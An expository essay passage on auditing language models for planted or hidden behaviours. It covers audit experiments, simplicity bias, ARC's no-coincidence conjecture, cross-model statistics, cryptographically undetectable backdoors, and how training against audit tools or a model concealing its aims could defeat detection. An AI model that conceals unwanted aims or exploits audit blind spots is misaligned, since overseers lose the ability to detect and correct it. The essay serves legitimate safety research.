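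An auditor of this kind judges what is suspicious from what it has learned about how assistants behave, much as CREED judges code by its knowledge of security practice, so it doesn't need statistics of normal weights. It does need a good guess about where to look, and it seems to work best when the behaviour is easy to recognise once provoked. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and auditors with summaries that described this directly still mistook it for excessive agreement with the user.

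The success rates don't measure false alarms, because an auditor could make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed. In the investigations, models with the honesty adjustment often confessed to faults they didn't have, and auditors wasted time on these false leads. Stronger auditors than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available and would probably be better at choosing questions and ignoring false leads.

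The planting method had a large effect on the scores. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in over 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, probably because it resembles how those models learned the behaviour. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

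Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which way of planting defects, if any, best resembles the problems future frontier models will have. They acknowledge that they fine-tuned all their models narrowly, and that behaviour that emerges more diffusely may be harder to find. They recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, because a tool that does well on only one kind of planted defect could make auditors overconfident.

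## Theoretical arguments on whether the explanation carries over

Tests with planted defects don't show how well auditors would do on problems that arise on their own, but theory offers some guidance. The explanation from regular code would carry over to trained networks only if the networks were regular, their regularity reflected somebody's intentions, and auditors could exploit it. If it did carry over, an auditor's success would depend on how developers had trained the network.

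### Simple functions

A network's weights determine which function it computes, meaning which output it gives for every possible input. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so someone who picks weights at random may get some functions far more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that the common functions are simple ones. They used this bound:

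```
P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)
```

P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. The constants a and b depend on the kind of network but not on f. If a is 1, the upper limit on P(f) is about a million times lower for a function that takes 20 more bits to describe.

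The bound requires five conditions. The procedure that turns weights into a function must be simple and nonlinear. There must be many possible functions, and many more sets of weights than functions. Finally, the procedure must not produce mainly pseudorandom functions, which have short descriptions but look complex by any practical measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this last condition perhaps the least understood.

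Even under these conditions, the bound doesn't prove that simple functions are common. A function with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output has 2^7 = 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions. If all of them were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^−128. This is compatible with the bound, because no function needs many more than 128 bits to describe.

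The evidence for the bias is therefore experimental. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven such inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, drew random weights up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, which also roughly describes how often English words occur. For the function in place r of the ranking, the law gives

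```
P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 · r)
```

The most common function should therefore come up about 1.1% of the time. If the law holds for the whole ranking, about half of all random networks compute one of the 2^64 most common functions, which make up only one in 18 billion billion of all possible functions. All the functions that came up often were simple.

To extend the argument from random weights to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assume that training is roughly equally likely to end at any setting of the weights that fits the training data. If so, a trained network will usually compute one of the simpler functions that fit.

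The bias also depends on the network's design. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, calculated how similar the outputs of very wide networks with random weights are for different inputs. For two unrelated inputs (correlation 0), their formula gives a correlation of 0.32 after one layer of ReLU units, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. A deep network of this kind gives nearly the same output for every input, which is about as simple as a function can be. But if about 0.4 is subtracted from every ReLU's output so that it averages zero, the correlation shrinks towards 0 with depth and the network behaves like a random function. The correlation also shrinks towards 0 with tanh, another common choice of unit.

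Simplicity bias would help an auditor because exceptions with arbitrary triggers should rarely arise by accident. Suppose a network behaves normally except after one arbitrary sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Specifying the sequence takes 5 · log2(100,000) ≈ 83 bits, so with a = 1 the exception lowers the upper limit on the function's probability by a factor of 2^83. But a harmful aim needn't be arbitrary, and "Give whatever answer gets the highest score" may well be simpler than a full account of what the developers want.

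A simple function also doesn't need regular weights. In this theory, the bias favours a function because a huge number of different sets of weights compute it, and the stronger the bias, the larger that number. An auditor who inspects weights has to deal with whichever of those sets the network has.

### A structured world

Another argument for regularity is based on the training data. In a forum discussion of Olah and colleagues' work on circuits, someone asked whether anyone could interpret Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Predicting a cell's next state is easy, but predicting its state after a million steps seems to require simulating every step.

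Another participant replied that some computations probably can't be interpreted, and gave the example of SHA-256, a hash function that scrambles any file into a short code. The physical world, by contrast, contains things like trees and cars, which recur often and behave similarly despite differences in detail, so a network trained on it could well reflect its structure. Others pointed out that even the Game of Life has many recurring patterns, which an algorithm called Hashlife uses to simulate it much faster. The designers of SHA-256 made sure that no such shortcut would work on it.

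This argument fits the finding that separately trained image classifiers all detect curves. It also implies that a network may lack structure if its training data lacks it. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention an experiment in which networks learned randomly assigned labels for photographs almost as quickly as the real ones. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so these networks must have memorised them.

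But the structure of the world mainly explains what a network represents, not what it does with the information. If a network acquires an unwanted aim because of how its training scored answers, that aim needn't resemble anything in the photographs or text. In the same discussion, one participant worried that researchers would explain 95% of a network but miss something like deception in the other 5%. The reply was that a mechanism this important would probably not stay hidden unless it was deliberately obscured. That is plausible for a mechanism the network uses all the time, but less so for one it rarely uses.

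### No author and no beliefs

Nobody chooses a network's weights so that other people can read them, and a network has no functions called `unlock` or variables called `from_user`. In code, such names are evidence of what the author wanted, independent of what the code does, so a bug finder can compare a function's name with its behaviour. Researchers can label a neuron after studying it, but if they derive the label from the neuron's behaviour, it gives an auditor no independent evidence to compare with that behaviour.

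Looking for contradictions doesn't work the same way either. Two lines of code can contradict each other because both express a programmer's beliefs about the same fact. In a language model, one neuron may add 2 to the score for "Paris" as the next word while another subtracts 3. These don't contradict each other, because the network combines evidence by adding such contributions, and only the total matters. Training also leaves behind some large weights that play no useful role, so an auditor can't assume that every part has a purpose.

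One could reply that training supplies a purpose, because it adjusts the weights to improve the network's score. An auditor who finds a large and elaborate mechanism can therefore reasonably infer that it probably helped with some of the training data. This inference concerns what the training rewarded, which may not be what the developers wanted. If a network has learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring, all its parts may still work together perfectly.

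A related forum essay on AI safety argues that people can write reliable software because they develop a program together with their understanding of why it works, and ideally with automatic checks of some of its properties. The essay concludes that there is no point in trying to verify an opaque system after it is built.

Commenters reasonably objected that design and verification can happen without implementation. People understood Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others, long before anyone could run it on a computer. Security researchers have also worked out what many malicious programs do without help from the people who wrote them.

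The essay's conclusion is too strong, but its argument helps explain why code is easy to analyse. The people who wrote the malicious programs still had to understand them, and a person can keep only fairly simple reasons in mind, which limits how complicated the reasons for a program's behaviour are likely to be. Training has no such limit, because it can keep any change that improves the score, even if nobody could explain why it works. If the reasons for a network's behaviour are simple anyway, that must be due to something like simplicity bias or the structure of the data.

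### The no-coincidence conjecture

An auditor might not need a network to have a human author if surprising behaviour always came from some special structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a mathematical conjecture. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, there ought to be an explanation.

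The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never lose information. Each circuit C turns 3n bits into another 3n bits. C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two requirements:

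1. For every circuit C with the property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1 (V accepts).
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

A circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each one produces an output ending in n zeros with a probability of about 2^−n. The probability that none of them does is

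```
(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)
```

For n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs and each has a 1 in 32 chance of producing the forbidden output, so the probability that none does is roughly 1 in 10^14. Yet some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, so it never produces the forbidden output from these inputs. The advice string would describe structure of this kind.

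The property resembles a safety claim in which the forbidden action is an output ending in zeros. The Center deliberately chose a property that testing can't establish. In an earlier version, the circuit had to output 1 for every input, which V could have checked well enough by trying a few random inputs. In the final version, a typical circuit produces a forbidden output on only 1 in 2^n of the relevant inputs, and random tests will miss those if n is large.

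The figure of 99% is essential because at 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and the Center think is false. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever a problem's solutions are easy to check, every case without a solution has a short proof that none exists. With 99%, V may accept a circuit merely because the circuit has some unusual structure that could give it the property. Many theoretical computer scientists still think the 99% version is false, according to a reply in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

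If the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that even very rare behaviour leaves some trace in a circuit's structure, whether or not anyone designed the circuit to be readable. That would be encouraging, but it would give an auditor much less than a safety test, because V can accept circuits that don't have the property. For example, by the same kind of calculation, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n has the property with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit that has the property, so it will probably have to accept all circuits of this kind, including the 63% that can take the forbidden action.

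The second requirement also covers only random circuits. Trained networks are far from random, so V could accept all of them, safe or not, without violating the conjecture. And the conjecture is only about whether suitable advice exists, so finding it could still take too long.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* allows for explanations as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use them, for example to estimate the probability of a very rare failure. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope of finding one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. *Returning to ARC*, by the Center's returning executive director, calls the plan to detect misalignment with such explanations an ambitious bet.

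Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version of the conjecture for networks with random weights and tanh units. In this version, the surprising property is that none of the 2^n inputs consisting of n values of −1 or 1 produces an output of n negative numbers. The details seem to need adjusting. If the outputs are independent, each has a 2^−n probability of being all negative, so about 37% of random networks would have the property by chance, and V would have to accept far more than 1% of random networks. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true, but they note that if the original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

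### Comparing a few networks

A statistical bug finder needs neither an author's explanation nor a mathematical one, only enough examples. Suppose an auditor treats each independently trained model as one example and looks for rules that nearly all of them follow. With the formula that Engler and colleagues used for code and their usual baseline of p0 = 0.9, full agreement among n models gives

```
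z = (1 − 0.9) / √(0.9 · 0.1 / n) = √n / 3
```

Five models therefore give a z of 0.75, and z passes 2, a common threshold for statistical significance, only with more than 36 models. An exact calculation gives a similar result. If each model had a 90% chance of following the rule, five models would all follow it 59% of the time, and 36 models would all follow it 2.3% of the time.

These are the figures for full agreement, when there is no exception to report. If one model breaks the rule, the auditor needs at least 55 models for z to pass 2:

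| Models | z if all agree | z if one differs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| 36 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 55 | 2.47 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

A lower baseline gives a higher z-score. With p0 = 0.5, full agreement gives z = √n, so five models are enough to exceed 2. But this shows only that the models agree more often than coin tosses would, which is a very weak reason to treat their common behaviour as correct.

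The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, although developers use similar architectures, training methods and public text. If the models' behaviour has a correlation of ρ between any two of them, n models are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)
```

With ρ = 0.5, five models provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, and even a million provide only as much as 2. However many models the auditor collects, z can't exceed 2 unless ρ is below about 2.8%.

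Looking for deviations cannot reveal a flaw that every model shares. The flaw would get the highest possible score as a rule, and the first model without it would look abnormal. This risk is greater for models than for human-written code, because code reflects many separate decisions by thousands of programmers, while a few companies that reward their models in similar ways could easily give them all the same flaw.

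### Parts and inputs as examples

An auditor could get around the small number of models by taking examples from inside a single network, much as Engler and colleagues found all their examples inside Linux. A large network has millions of neurons and thousands of attention heads, but it is hard to decide what counts as a rule for them. Most neurons have no shared requirement like the one in Linux that every function that acquires a lock must release it. Training adjusts neurons together, and once one does a job well, there is little to gain from another doing the same. Differences between neurons are therefore normal and not a sign of error. Families such as the curve detectors are an exception, because the auditor can use the symmetry of their task to work out in advance which parts should match.

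Inputs are a more promising source of examples, because an auditor can produce as many as needed without another network. A rule could then be "the model refuses this kind of request in every language" or "the answer doesn't depend on the user's employer". If a model follows the rule in 999 of 1,000 cases, the remaining case deserves a closer look. But the auditor has to decide which inputs the model should treat alike, whereas in code, programmers' conventions provide the expected pattern.

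The sample also has to include the exception. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, the auditor needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. And if a model flatters the user in every conversation, the auditor again has no deviation to find.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies when a defender can detect that an attacker has altered a function to change its output on a particular input. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen input. The defender can succeed efficiently if the functions are efficiently learnable, that is, if an algorithm can quickly approximate any of them from examples. For some functions, such as decision trees of polynomial size, defence is even easier than learning. For arbitrary circuits of polynomial size, however, efficient defence is impossible under certain cryptographic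 assumptions. An auditor's chances of detecting such a change in a trained network therefore depend partly on whether trained networks compute simpler functions than arbitrary circuits do.

Rules could also describe how a network arrives at its output. Suppose a model normally examines a file's contents before reporting that the file is safe. If it reaches the same answer for one file through a different mechanism, an auditor might want to know why, even if the output looks normal. The Alignment Research Center calls this task mechanistic anomaly detection. It doesn't require a hundred models, but it does require an explanation of the usual mechanism. An unusual mechanism may also be harmless.

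### Ordinary training and deliberate concealment

If auditors rely on regularity, someone who controls training can try to defeat them, as programmers do when they obfuscate code. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some kinds of network, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient test can detect. Some of these assumptions concern mathematical objects called lattices. Anthropic found a new attack on lattice problems in November 2026, but according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it requires a quantum computer and works only on lattices with special structure.

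In the proof, the trainer deliberately hides a behaviour in the network by replacing some of the random numbers used in training with numbers that only look random, and keeps a key that controls the behaviour. In ordinary training, the numbers are random and nobody has a key. The result therefore rules out a detector that works against every possible trainer, but gives no reason to expect undetectable behaviour to arise by accident.

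Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who acts only through the labels of training examples can't get this kind of protection, because a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same trigger. This result doesn't help an auditor who has never seen an example of the trigger.

Ordinary training could still make networks harder to audit. If developers include an audit tool's result in the training score, they reward any network that passes, including one that has the unwanted behaviour in a form the tool can't detect. A capable model that tried to conceal its aims would cause a similar problem. Developers can reduce the first risk by keeping some audit tools out of training and using them for the final audit.
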